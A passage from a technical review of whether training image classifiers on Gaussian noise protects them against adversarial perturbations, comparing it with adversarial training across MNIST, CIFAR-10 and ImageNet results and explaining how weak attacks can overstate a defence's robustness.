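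If the loss inside this region is 10, the region adds only about 0.00000003 to the average loss over noise, so training on noise does almost nothing to correct it. Adversarial training instead uses the worst-case loss, which is at least 10 for any budget of 0.05 or more. If an attack finds the region, the next training step on that image mainly acts to lower the loss there.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) studies this problem in theory and in experiments on standard datasets. In high dimensions, finding a random perturbation that fools the classifier can take exponentially many samples, even for an image that is highly susceptible to attack. Defences that rely on random perturbations may therefore need computation that grows exponentially with the dimension. The paper traces the problem to the margin between typical images and the decision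 boundary. In a modified setup without this margin, the probability that a random perturbation causes an error stays above a fixed constant, however large the dimension.

Pictures of the decision boundary can also miss thin regions of error. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) plots two-dimensional slices of image space around a sample. In a slice along two random directions, the boundary is very far from the image. In other slices it is close, nearly flat in some places and highly curved in others. Low error in noise is therefore weak evidence that a noise-trained network has no thin regions of error, though these results don't prove that such networks have many.

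### What a flat boundary implies

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, showed that the distance from an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary is larger in a random direction than in the worst direction by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. The value of √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images and about 388 for ImageNet images. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise, assuming a linear classifier with random weights, and extended their estimates to boundaries that are approximately flat near the image.

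Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat a boundary has to be. To measure curvature, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary between two classes at a given point and stays on one side of it. The radius of curvature is the smallest radius of these balls over both sides and all boundary points, and it is infinite for a flat boundary.

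They also considered an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only from combinations of m random directions. If the boundary is flat enough, this attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. The perturbation is random noise when m = 1 and an ordinary attack when m = d. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does, which may still be too small to see. Robustness to fully random noise therefore does not protect against noise that an attacker can partly choose.

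The flatness condition is very strict. For a single random direction on CIFAR-10, it requires a radius of curvature more than 15,000 times the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 0.2, the radius must exceed 3,000, whereas opposite corners of the pixel range are only 55 apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real networks may follow the rule without meeting it.

The networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested followed the prediction closely. They tested LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the larger networks VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For random subspaces with between a quarter and a hundredth of all dimensions, the perturbations they found averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. They also changed a network's answer without visibly changing the picture, by adding a combination of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different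 sizes and positions.

Their evidence for low curvature is less direct. Because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, they plotted the boundary in two-dimensional slices through an image, each spanned by the shortest adversarial perturbation and one random direction. The boundary looked nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. Such a slice would seldom show a region that is narrow in many other directions.

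The theorem compares two distances for a finished network. Doubling the network's tolerance of noise would double its distance to the boundary only if the boundary stayed flat during noise training. Noise training rewards moving the boundary away in typical random directions, which a network can do by bending the boundary outwards almost everywhere and leaving the nearest point where it was. This would fit Ford and colleagues' finding that noise training increased tolerance of noise more than it increased distance to the boundary.

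### How many noisy copies a guaranteed margin needs

The calculations so far have assumed an unlimited number of noisy copies. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked how much protection a finite number can guarantee. They measured protection by the margin, which is the shortest distance from any training point to the classifier's decision boundary. They assume that the classifier labels every original and noisy training point correctly. The guaranteed margin is the smallest margin among all such classifiers.

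For linear classifiers, guaranteeing a margin above zero takes at least d + 1 added points in total, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that is 3,073 points. With fewer, some linear classifier can fit all the data and still have a boundary that passes exactly through a training point. If we already knew the boundary with the largest possible margin, d + 1 well-placed points would be enough to force the classifier to use it. Augmentation that only perturbs existing images can need more, and for some datasets it must add at least one point per training image.

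Random noise uses its points much less efficiently. Rajput and colleagues modelled it as displacements of a fixed length R in random directions, which is close to Gaussian noise in high dimensions. With N added points in total, the guaranteed margin is, with probability 1 − q, at most

R · √( (2 ln N + 2 ln(1/q)) / d ).

For 10 million points in 3,072 dimensions and q = 0.01, the guaranteed margin is 0.12R. Raising it to R would require N to be around e^(d/2), or 10 to the power 667. Noise only as long as the desired margin therefore cannot guarantee that margin in practice.

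Longer noise works better, up to a limit. If the largest possible margin is γ and the noise is much longer than √d·γ, the noisy copies of the two classes can overlap so much that no linear classifier fits them all. Just below that limit, about d² copies of each training point are enough to guarantee a margin that is a fixed fraction of γ. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, the theorem's constants imply that about 9.4 million copies of each image, with noise ten times as long as γ, give a margin of at least 18% of γ with a probability of at least about 98%. It is not known whether linear classifiers need d² copies per point.

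Rajput and colleagues extended these results to a class of nonlinear classifiers called respectful classifiers. If several training points with the same label lie close together, a respectful classifier gives that label to everything between them. Linear classifiers are respectful, and so are nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training point. For respectful classifiers, a guarantee can require about d + 1 added points around every training image, because enclosing a point in d dimensions takes at least that many. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, but a training run of 200 epochs adds only 200 points per image.

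Training on 200 noisy copies may still help, because the guarantee covers the worst classifier that fits the data, and gradient descent may well find a better one. It is also not known whether neural networks are respectful, although Rajput and colleagues cite experiments in which networks often kept the same label along straight lines between images of one class. The assumption of a perfect fit fails for ImageNet, where noise-trained networks misclassified many of their noisy training images. And the theorem concerns the distance from training images to the boundary, whereas an attacker usually starts from new images. The results do show that fitting a realistic number of noisy copies does not by itself ensure a useful margin, so any gain must depend on how networks learn and generalise.

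### Calculating the average instead of sampling it

If the shortage of samples were the main problem, computing the average over noise directly would solve it. In *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) propose replacing the noisy copies with a formula. Ideally, they would train on the clean loss plus the expected loss under noise. The expected loss is too hard to compute for most networks, so they substitute the loss of the expected output, which compares the label with the network's average output over the noise.

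The calculation uses the properties of a common network unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero. If noise gives a unit's input a mean m and a standard deviation s, the unit's average output is

m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. For m = 0 and s = 1 this is 0.40, although without noise the unit would output 0. Alfadly and colleagues apply the formula to the first layer of ReLU units and treat the rest of the network as approximately linear. The method then needs one extra run of the network per image, however many noisy copies it replaces.

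They tested the method with two older networks, LeNet and AlexNet, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most experiments it improved robustness to noise more than adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of each image to the dataset, and it needs much less computation.

However, for the usual loss functions, the substitute (the loss of the average output) is never larger than the average loss, and it can be much smaller. In the linear model, the average output under noise equals the output on the clean image, so the substitute loses the penalty term σ²‖w‖² entirely. Any benefit in a network must therefore come from its nonlinear parts. Even an exact formula for the expected loss would not solve the problem of thin regions, because a region with a probability of 3 in a billion has almost no effect on an exact average either.

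### Choosing a better distribution

A different remedy is to keep training on random perturbations but stop drawing them from a Gaussian. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, show that one can rewrite the worst-case loss as an average, provided one is free to choose the distribution of the perturbations:

max over δ of L(x + δ) = max over distributions λ of E_(δ drawn from λ) [ L(x + δ) ].

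The perturbations δ must stay within the budget, and the best distribution puts more weight where the loss is high. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that restates the argument, gives it an explicit form. Under a mild condition on the loss, the probability density at δ is

max(0, L(x + δ) − c) / k.

The constant k controls how concentrated the distribution is, and c is then the value that makes the probabilities add up to one. Perturbations with a loss below c are never drawn. As k approaches zero, c rises towards the maximum loss, and the distribution shrinks to only the worst perturbations.

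Gaussian augmentation uses one fixed distribution for every image and every stage of training, but the best distribution depends on the image, its label and the current network. The best distribution is also non-Gaussian and favors some directions over others. According to the 2021 paper, this preference for certain directions is the more important difference. Robey samples from an approximation to the best distribution by repeatedly stepping in the direction that raises the loss and adding a little randomness each time. PGD is a special case of this procedure.

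On CIFAR-10 the procedure gave slightly higher robust accuracy than adversarial training with PGD (51.7% against 48.1%). But the comparison includes no noise-trained network, so it does not measure how much robust accuracy is lost because the noise is Gaussian. The approximation is also rough, because it sets c to zero and draws each perturbation with a probability proportional to its loss.

In the linear model, only movement along w can change the output, and Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image puts on average 1/3,072 of its squared length in that direction. So a perturbation of length 0.1 aimed along w moves the image as far towards the boundary as noise of length 5.5 typically does. In a network, the most damaging direction differs from image to image and shifts as the weights change, so searching for it during training requires repeated gradient calculations.

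## Measured gains against adversarial attacks, and what vulnerability remains

Training on noise does not search for the most damaging direction, and the effect is clearest when random and adversarial perturbations are exactly the same size. In one of their MNIST control runs, Goodfellow and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value of every training image by 0.25. Their one-step attack also raises or lowers every value by 0.25, so, ignoring clipping, both kinds of perturbation come from the same set of 2^784 (about 10^236) possibilities. Training on the random perturbations lowered the error rate under attack by only 3 points, while training on the adversarial ones lowered it by more than 70. In a linear model with equal weights, a typical random perturbation moves the score √784 = 28 times less than the attack does.

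After noise training, the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 97.3%, compared with 97.6% after standard training and 81.4% after adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a similar control experiment that used several types of random noise in place of adversarial images, and the noise did not help there either.

Ford and colleagues found a benefit from noise training, partly because they measured the distance to the nearest error as well as counting errors. Their PGD search stopped at an ℓ2 distance of 1, and if it found no error within that range, they recorded the distance as 1. This cap probably hides part of adversarial training's lead over noise training on this measure. They also measured robust accuracy, using 100 PGD steps of size ε/25, enough to cross the allowed region twice. They call the improvement moderate but show the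 results only in a bar chart, without giving figures for it.

A defence can also appear to work because it leaves the network's gradient close to zero or otherwise useless to an attacker, even though misclassified images remain just as close to the original. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences of this kind and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so they recommend testing new defences in such noise as a quick check. This check doesn't help in judging noise training, which improves accuracy in noise whether or not it moves the nearest error farther away. A more useful check is to give the attack more steps and see whether it finds more errors.

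### ImageNet: a gain at very small budgets

Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare with their own, because no public one withstood white-box PGD. Rusak and colleagues later obtained an adversarially trained network from another group and attacked both it and their noise-trained ResNet-50, mainly to check that noise training had not made the ResNet-50 easier to fool. They used PGD for ℓ∞ perturbations and DDN for ℓ2 perturbations. DDN is a gradient-based attack that adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction. Both attacks ran for 200 steps, and the results were much the same with 100.

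| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.12 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

(The appendix gives the ℓ2 budget as 0.125. The clean accuracies also differ slightly from the 76.1% and 75.9% that the paper reports elsewhere for the standard and noise-trained networks.)

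Noise training raised robust accuracy by 8 points against the ℓ2 attack and 10 against the ℓ∞ attack, without reducing clean accuracy. The ℓ2 attack lowered the standard network's accuracy by 34 points and the noise-trained network's by 26, so noise training prevented a little under a quarter of the loss. The ℓ∞ attack lowered their accuracy by 57 and 47 points, so noise training prevented about a sixth of the loss. The adversarially trained network lost only 2 points under each attack.

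These budgets are extremely small. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked image in an uncompressed 8-bit format would round every value back to the original. The noise-trained network's accuracy still fell from 75.3% to 28.1% under this ℓ∞ attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, an attacker can change all 150,528 values by about 0.08 steps each, or a single value by about 31 steps. The training noise had a typical ℓ2 length of 135, over a thousand times this budget.

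With no attack, the noise-trained network is 15 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.12, it is 9 points less accurate. Noise training is therefore the better choice for some smaller budgets, but the noise-trained network's accuracy falls quickly at budgets that barely affect the adversarially trained network.

Rusak and colleagues also trained a classifier on noise from a generator, a small second network that kept learning which noise confused the classifier most. The generator could choose any distribution for the noise but had to draw each pixel's noise independently, so it could not create patterns across the image. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 39.0 for the standard network, 74.8 after Gaussian noise training, and 136.7 after training with the generator.

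Under attack, however, the generator-trained network kept 50.1% accuracy for ℓ2 and 28.6% for ℓ∞, at most about one point more than with Gaussian noise training. If the decision boundary were flat, nearly doubling the tolerated noise would also have nearly doubled the distance to the closest error, which should have raised robust accuracy much more. This suggests that a better distribution for each pixel's noise adds little protection as long as the noise is independent across pixels.

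### MNIST: the gain fades as the budget grows

On MNIST, the same method at first looks much stronger. Rusak and colleagues trained with σ = 0.5 and used 100-step attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, robust accuracy rose from 73.2% after standard training to 89.2%, so noise training prevented about 60% of the accuracy loss. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it rose from 55.8% to 73.6%, preventing about 40%. Handwritten digits, unlike ImageNet photographs, stay recognisable enough in strong noise for a network to reach a very low error in noise at a high σ. The flat-boundary formula then predicts a long distance to the boundary.

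Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, tested a budget three times as large, ℓ∞ 0.3. They used the same network design as Rusak and colleagues but a different training schedule. They mainly tested whether training penalties that need little compute could replace adversarial training, but they also trained some networks with noise alone. They attacked the networks with two versions of 40-step white-box PGD. One increased the usual loss, and the other reduced the correct class's raw-score lead over the other classes.

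| Training | Clean | White-box, loss | White-box, scores | Black-box PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 99.4% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 80.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 11.8% | 19.6% | 89.7% |
| Noise, σ = 0.7 | 99.1% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 89.1% |
| Noise, σ = 1.0 | 98.2% | 1.9% | 9.3% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.2% | 93.9% | 96.8% |

True robust accuracy is at most the lower of the two white-box figures, which is 11.8% at σ = 0.5. Even a single-step attack on the scores reduced the accuracy of a network with standard training to 0.2%, so training on noise alone prevented roughly an eighth of the loss of accuracy. The gain fell from substantial to slight when the ℓ∞ budget was tripled.

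White-box accuracy rises with σ up to about 0.7 and then collapses. Too little training may explain part of the collapse, since Shafahi and colleagues found that longer training helped. At σ = 0.5, a run with a quarter as many training steps was only 5.2% accurate against the attack on the loss and 2.0% against the attack on the scores. But noise with σ = 1 also obscures most of the detail in a digit, so the network has less to learn from, however long it trains.

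Adversarial training has an advantage on MNIST that it lacks on photographs, because most pixels in a digit image are close to 0 or 1. Ford and colleagues note that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues seems to have learned a threshold, treating values above a cut-off as ink and values below it as blank. An attack that can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move a pixel from 0 past 0.5, so a threshold at 0.5 undoes the attack.

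Noise of σ = 0.5 would push 16% of blank pixels past that threshold. A network trained on such noise probably does better by averaging neighbouring pixels, which cancels independent noise but preserves any shift the neighbours share, and an attacker can supply such a shift. Conversely, the thresholding network handles random noise poorly. In Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for a network with standard training.

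Shafahi and colleagues also looked at what noise changes inside the network. An attack succeeds once the raw score of some other class k overtakes the score of the correct class y. If the scores change roughly linearly with the input, the ℓ∞ perturbation this requires is about

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁,

where z stands for a score. The top is the lead of the correct class, and the bottom is how fast the attacker can reduce that lead by changing every pixel at once. On MNIST, noise training mostly increased the lead and reduced the slope in the bottom of the fraction only slightly. Adversarial training reduced the lead, but it reduced the slope by far more. This fits Bishop's approximation, in which the noise penalty on steep slopes almost vanishes near images that the network already classifies with confidence.

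### Why black-box results flatter noise training

Noise training with σ = 0.5 comes within 7 points of adversarial training in the last column of the MNIST table, which reports the black-box attack, but trails it by 74 points or more in the white-box columns. The black-box attacker computed perturbations on a network with standard training, which strongly favors the noise-trained network. Such perturbations exploit the patterns that the standard network relies on, including weak ones that noise training trains a network to ignore, so much of the perturbation may harm the noise-trained network little more than random noise would. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is at most 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, whereas the noise in training had a typical length of 14.

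An attacker who knew or guessed how the defender had trained the network could train a similar one on noise and compute perturbations on it. The choice of source network can greatly affect how often the perturbations succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues found that perturbations computed on their adversarially trained network fooled the standard network 40.9% of the time, less than half as often as perturbations computed on the standard network itself.

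Black-box tests can also mislead anyone choosing σ. As σ increases from 0.7 to 1.0, black-box accuracy falls by 6 points to a still respectable 83.1%, while white-box accuracy falls from 13.7% to 1.9%.

### CIFAR-10 and stronger attacks

White-box results for training with noise alone are harder to find on CIFAR-10, the dataset researchers use most often to compare defences. Every noise-trained CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues report was also trained with another penalty. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* reports results for noise alone, but on a simpler task, in which the researchers trained a separate small network to tell apart each pair of classes.

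After standard training, their attack could fool these networks on a median of 90% of test images. For each vulnerable image, they also drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as long as the shortest adversarial one they had found. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error in only 2.6% of cases. Training with large random noise did not significantly reduce the share of images open to attack and lowered accuracy a lot. This result is more negative than that of Ford and colleagues, but the noise was large and not Gaussian, and a count of vulnerable images can miss an increase in the perturbation length needed to cause an error on each one.

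Ford and colleagues counted errors on noisy images, and their counts allow a rough estimate of robustness on the full ten-class task. If the decision boundary were flat, about 40% of test images would lie within 0.31 of an error for their σ = 0.1 network. Its robust accuracy at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would then be below 60%, and possibly far below.

Results for other defences give a sense of scale. Researchers now usually report AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes as widely considered the most reliable test of adversarial robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses it to compare four kinds of fast adversarial training, which compute each perturbation in a single step. The best had a robust accuracy of 76.1% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 62.1% at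 4/255 and 42.4% at 8/255. Each budget had its own network, so clean accuracy also changed, falling from 89.0% at the smallest budget to 79.8% at the largest.

At 8/255, the same method scored 51.3% against PGD with 50 steps, 9 points more than against AutoAttack. The PGD results for noise training may therefore be too high as well. The simplest of the four methods had the highest clean accuracy at that budget, 84.9%, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero.

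*One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 84.4% against ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5, and 67.5% against ℓ∞ perturbations with a budget of 8/255. The defence combines a retrained classifier with a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbation from images. The attack was a version of PGD that averages the gradient over many random draws, which matters when the defence is random. Gaussian noise is one part of the method, and removing it lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points for ℓ2 and 2.2 points for ℓ∞.

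The budgets in all these experiments are easier to compare after conversion to common units:

| Dataset | Budget | Greatest ℓ2 length | Change per value if spread evenly, in 8-bit steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.7 | 8 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 1.5 | 1.5 | 14 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.1 | 2.8 | 26 |
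| MNIST | ℓ∞ 0.3 | 8.4 | 77 |

The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is 31 times the budget at which the noise-trained ImageNet network kept 28.1% accuracy. Even 2/255, at which networks trained with fast adversarial training still classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, is almost eight times that ImageNet budget. The datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, and ImageNet is the harder task because it has a thousand classes. Still, an improvement of 8 to 10 points at the ImageNet budgets gives little reason to expect useful protection at 8/255.

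### Noise inside the network

If noise training fails because few random draws point in a damaging direction, one remedy is to give the noise a more useful shape. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added shaped noise inside the network instead of to the image. They worked mainly with a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of clothing.

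They first trained the network normally and recorded how an attack changed the values in one of its layers. They used these changes to calculate a covariance matrix, which describes how much each value varies and which values vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer, so the noise was strongest in the directions that the attack disturbed most. Finally, they froze the network up to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images.

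To test whether the shape of the noise mattered, they compared this structured noise with two simpler kinds of the same average strength, one in which each value had its own noise level but varied independently, and one in which all values had the same level. With noise in the second layer and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy against AutoPGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) was 54% with structured noise, 37% with separate levels and 26% with equal levels. At a budget of 0.16, accuracy was 33%, 8% and 4%, and the network without noise scored 0%.

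The advantage depended on the layer and the attack. With noise in the first layer and a budget of 0.1, noise with separate levels scored 56%, equal noise 50% and structured noise 49%. Against the Square attack, which tries random changes instead of using gradients, structured noise scored 75% at a budget of 0.16 and noise with separate levels scored 71%.

In the same study, ordinary Gaussian noise augmentation generally protected the network better than structured noise did at low and medium attack budgets, and structured noise was better only against strong attacks. Combining structured noise with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 in the image worked better than either alone, mainly against strong attacks. Adversarial training did better than structured noise, keeping 74% accuracy against PGD with a budget of 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise.

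Preble and colleagues left the noise on during testing, for both Gaussian augmentation and structured noise, so their results do not show what noise in training does alone. Fresh noise at every step also makes the attacker's gradient less reliable. An attack that averages over many noise draws, like the one in *One Stone, Two Birds*, can overcome much of this. Preble and colleagues used standard library attacks and specify only their budget, so the accuracies they report for noisy networks may be too high.

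Shaping the noise did not require an attack. Preble and colleagues also calculated the noise covariance from the network's response to images with plain Gaussian noise. Against AutoPGD, this gave 69% accuracy at a budget of 0.04, compared with 72% when the covariance came from AutoPGD. At a budget of 0.18 it did better, with 33% compared with 25%. Gaussian noise has no preferred direction in the image, but the early layers amplify some directions more than others, and by the second layer its effect seems to have much the same shape as an attack's.

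## Noise combined with other training penalties, and gains that shrink under stronger attacks

Adding noise takes little computation, so several groups combined it with other training changes that also add little, hoping for a full defence. They reported large gains, but most of these disappeared when other researchers tested the same kinds of network with stronger attacks.

### Bounded units

Zantedeschi and colleagues paired noise with a bounded version of the ReLU unit. With ordinary ReLUs, a small disturbance in the image can grow from layer to layer. The bounded unit cuts its output off at a value t:

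f(x) = min(max(x, 0), t)

They set t to 1 and trained on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. They also derived a limit, independent of the weights, on how much the output of such a network can change. This guarantee is weak because it follows only from every output lying between 0 and t, so it holds for any two images, however different.

Their main evidence was the average perturbation needed to cause an error, as a fraction of the image's length. This rose from 0.202 for a standard network to 0.440 with noise and 0.471 with noise and bounded units. They concluded that successful attacks on their network would be visible. However, they measured these perturbations with the one-step attack, which can miss much shorter ones. They used attacks that search for the shortest perturbation only in their black-box tests. Against one of these attacks on CIFAR-10,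 the undefended network was slightly more accurate than theirs (77.8% versus 74.8%).

Four months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description and ran a white-box attack on it. Their attack looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where ℓ measures how far the class the attacker wants still trails the leading class. The attack tries different values of c to find the shortest perturbation that works. It succeeded every time on the first 1,000 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The average ℓ2 lengths were:

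| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded units | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise and bounded units | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Training with noise increased the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network by 30% on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, and the bounded units added almost nothing. These gains are far smaller than the doubling that the one-step attack suggested. The perturbed images also looked no more suspicious than those that fool an undefended network.

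### Penalties on the class scores

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed penalties on a network's logits, which are its raw class scores. Their main method penalises differences between the logits for an image and those for its adversarial version. As a control, they applied the same penalty to random pairs of clean images, which usually belong to different classes. To their surprise, this "clean logit pairing" also gave high robust accuracy. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing.

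Clean logit pairing worked best with Gaussian noise in the training images, and logit squeezing also used noise. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, squeezing with noise reached 86.4% robust accuracy against PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, clean logit pairing reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. The penalties add almost no training time, while adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long as standard training.

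Shafahi and colleagues asked whether noise and a penalty that takes little compute could replace adversarial training. They estimated the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation an attacker needs by dividing the correct class's lead over another class by the rate at which the attacker can reduce that lead. The attacker does best by changing every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that reduces the lead, so the rate is the sum, over all pixel values, of the absolute differences between the slopes of the two classes' scores. If the lead is 6 and the sum is 300, the attacker needs ε = 0.02, or about 5/255. The network becomes harder to fool if the lead grows, if the slopes shrink, or if the slopes of the two scores become more similar, so that lowering one score also lowers the other.

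The estimate is good for small budgets and rough for large ones. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it predicted that 55.0% of test images would withstand a budget of 8/255, and 56.2% withstood the one-step attack. For an adversarially trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.7%, but about 95% withstood the attack. The close match on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula and the one-step attack both use only the slopes at the clean image. When the same network was attacked with 20 steps of PGD, 45.8% of test images withstood it.

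Shafahi and colleagues tried to shrink the slopes as adversarial training does, but with two cheap penalties. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others with

1 − α + α/N for the correct class and α/N for each other class,

where N is the number of classes and α sets the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and α = 0.95, the targets are 0.145 and 0.095. A network that matches them exactly gives the correct class a lead of only 0.42, compared with 3.7 when α = 0.2. Logit squeezing adds to the loss the overall size of all scores in the batch, multiplied by a strength β.

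### Why the penalties needed noise

Neither penalty helped alone. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, white-box PGD reduced every network trained with label smoothing or logit squeezing but no noise to 0% accuracy. The formula shows one reason why. A network can satisfy either penalty by dividing all its scores by ten, which also divides the lead and the slopes by ten and doesn't move the boundary. In the measurements, label smoothing shrank the slopes, but it shrank the lead slightly more. Zantedeschi and colleagues had also found that label smoothing made a network easier to fool.

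Training with both Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) and label smoothing (α = 0.2) gave 76.8% accuracy against 40-step PGD, compared with about 12% for noise alone. The best MNIST network trained this way, with σ = 0.3 and α = 0.95, reached 83.6% after two million training steps, still below the 93.2% from adversarial training. Combining noise with label smoothing made the logits' gradients with respect to the input smaller and more alike. Combining noise with logit squeezing also shrank these gradients, and it increased the correct class's logit lead over the other classes.

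Shafahi and colleagues' explanation for this is that real photographs occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible images, so a penalty computed on them controls the network's slopes only there. An attack moves the image outside that part, where the penalty was never applied. Noisy copies also lie outside it, so training on them keeps the slopes small in the area around each image too.

As support, they note that weaker noise worked better against one-step attacks and stronger noise against many-step attacks, which can travel further from the region that training has flattened. The CIFAR-10 results only partly support this. With α = 0.95, raising σ from 0.08 to 0.12 increased accuracy from 43.0% to 53.9% against PGD aimed at raising the loss, but slightly reduced it, from 41.3% to 40.7%, against PGD aimed at reducing the correct class's lead over the other classes. Both attacks were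 allowed to move the image equally far, so distance cannot explain the difference. The stronger noise may just have made the loss harder for PGD to increase.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-10, combining logit squeezing with Gaussian noise appeared to beat adversarial training against attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network that Shafahi and colleagues examined most closely used logit squeezing with β = 10 and noise with σ = 30 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.12 on a 0 to 1 scale. It trained for 160,000 steps, while they estimated that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues took the equivalent of 640,000.

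| Attack | Noise and logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| One step, on the loss | 72.1% | 56.2% |
| 20-step PGD, on the loss | 52.3% | 45.8% |
| 20-step PGD, on the scores | 49.7% | 46.9% |
| 1,000-step PGD, on the scores | 40.9% | not given |

The network trained with noise and squeezing beats the adversarially trained one by 16 points against a single-step attack, 6.5 points against a twenty-step attack on the loss, and 3 points against a twenty-step attack on the scores. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is the less robust one against 1,000 steps. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020), a study of misleading robustness tests, reports 44.5% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy of 87.3%. Much stronger attacks therefore reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only a point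 or two, while the network trained with noise and squeezing lost 9 points from longer attacks alone.

The gain also shrank under longer attacks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A network with noise and squeezing scored 37.1% against 7 steps of PGD, 30.9% against 20 steps, 26.5% against 100 and 26.0% against 200. An adversarially trained network fell only from 20.1% to 16.5%. The network with noise and squeezing was still more accurate against the longest attack, but this was an easy comparison because the adversarial training used an attack of only two steps.

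Some of the other CIFAR-10 results are more worrying. One network, trained with α = 0.9 and σ = 0.12, had 33.9% accuracy against 20-step PGD but only 2.0% against the one-step attack. PGD could have used any perturbation available to the one-step attack, so it missed errors on nearly a third of all test images. Perturbations computed on a different network were also more effective than white-box PGD, reducing accuracy to about 10%. Another CIFAR-10 network had 46.8% accuracy when PGD worked on the loss and 19.3% when it worked on the scores.

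### How an attack can fail while the boundary stays put

Because PGD always climbs the loss, it can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but the network's answer is still correct. Suppose that in one direction the loss rises until a distance of 0.05, falls until 0.08, and then rises again until the answer changes at 0.2. An attack that starts at the clean image and takes steps of 0.01 will reach 0.05 and then move back and forth around it, no matter how many steps it takes. The test then counts the image as robust at a budget of 0.3, even though the answer changes at 0.2. A step of 0.1 would carry the attack past the dip, and a run that starts at 0.15 would already be beyond it.

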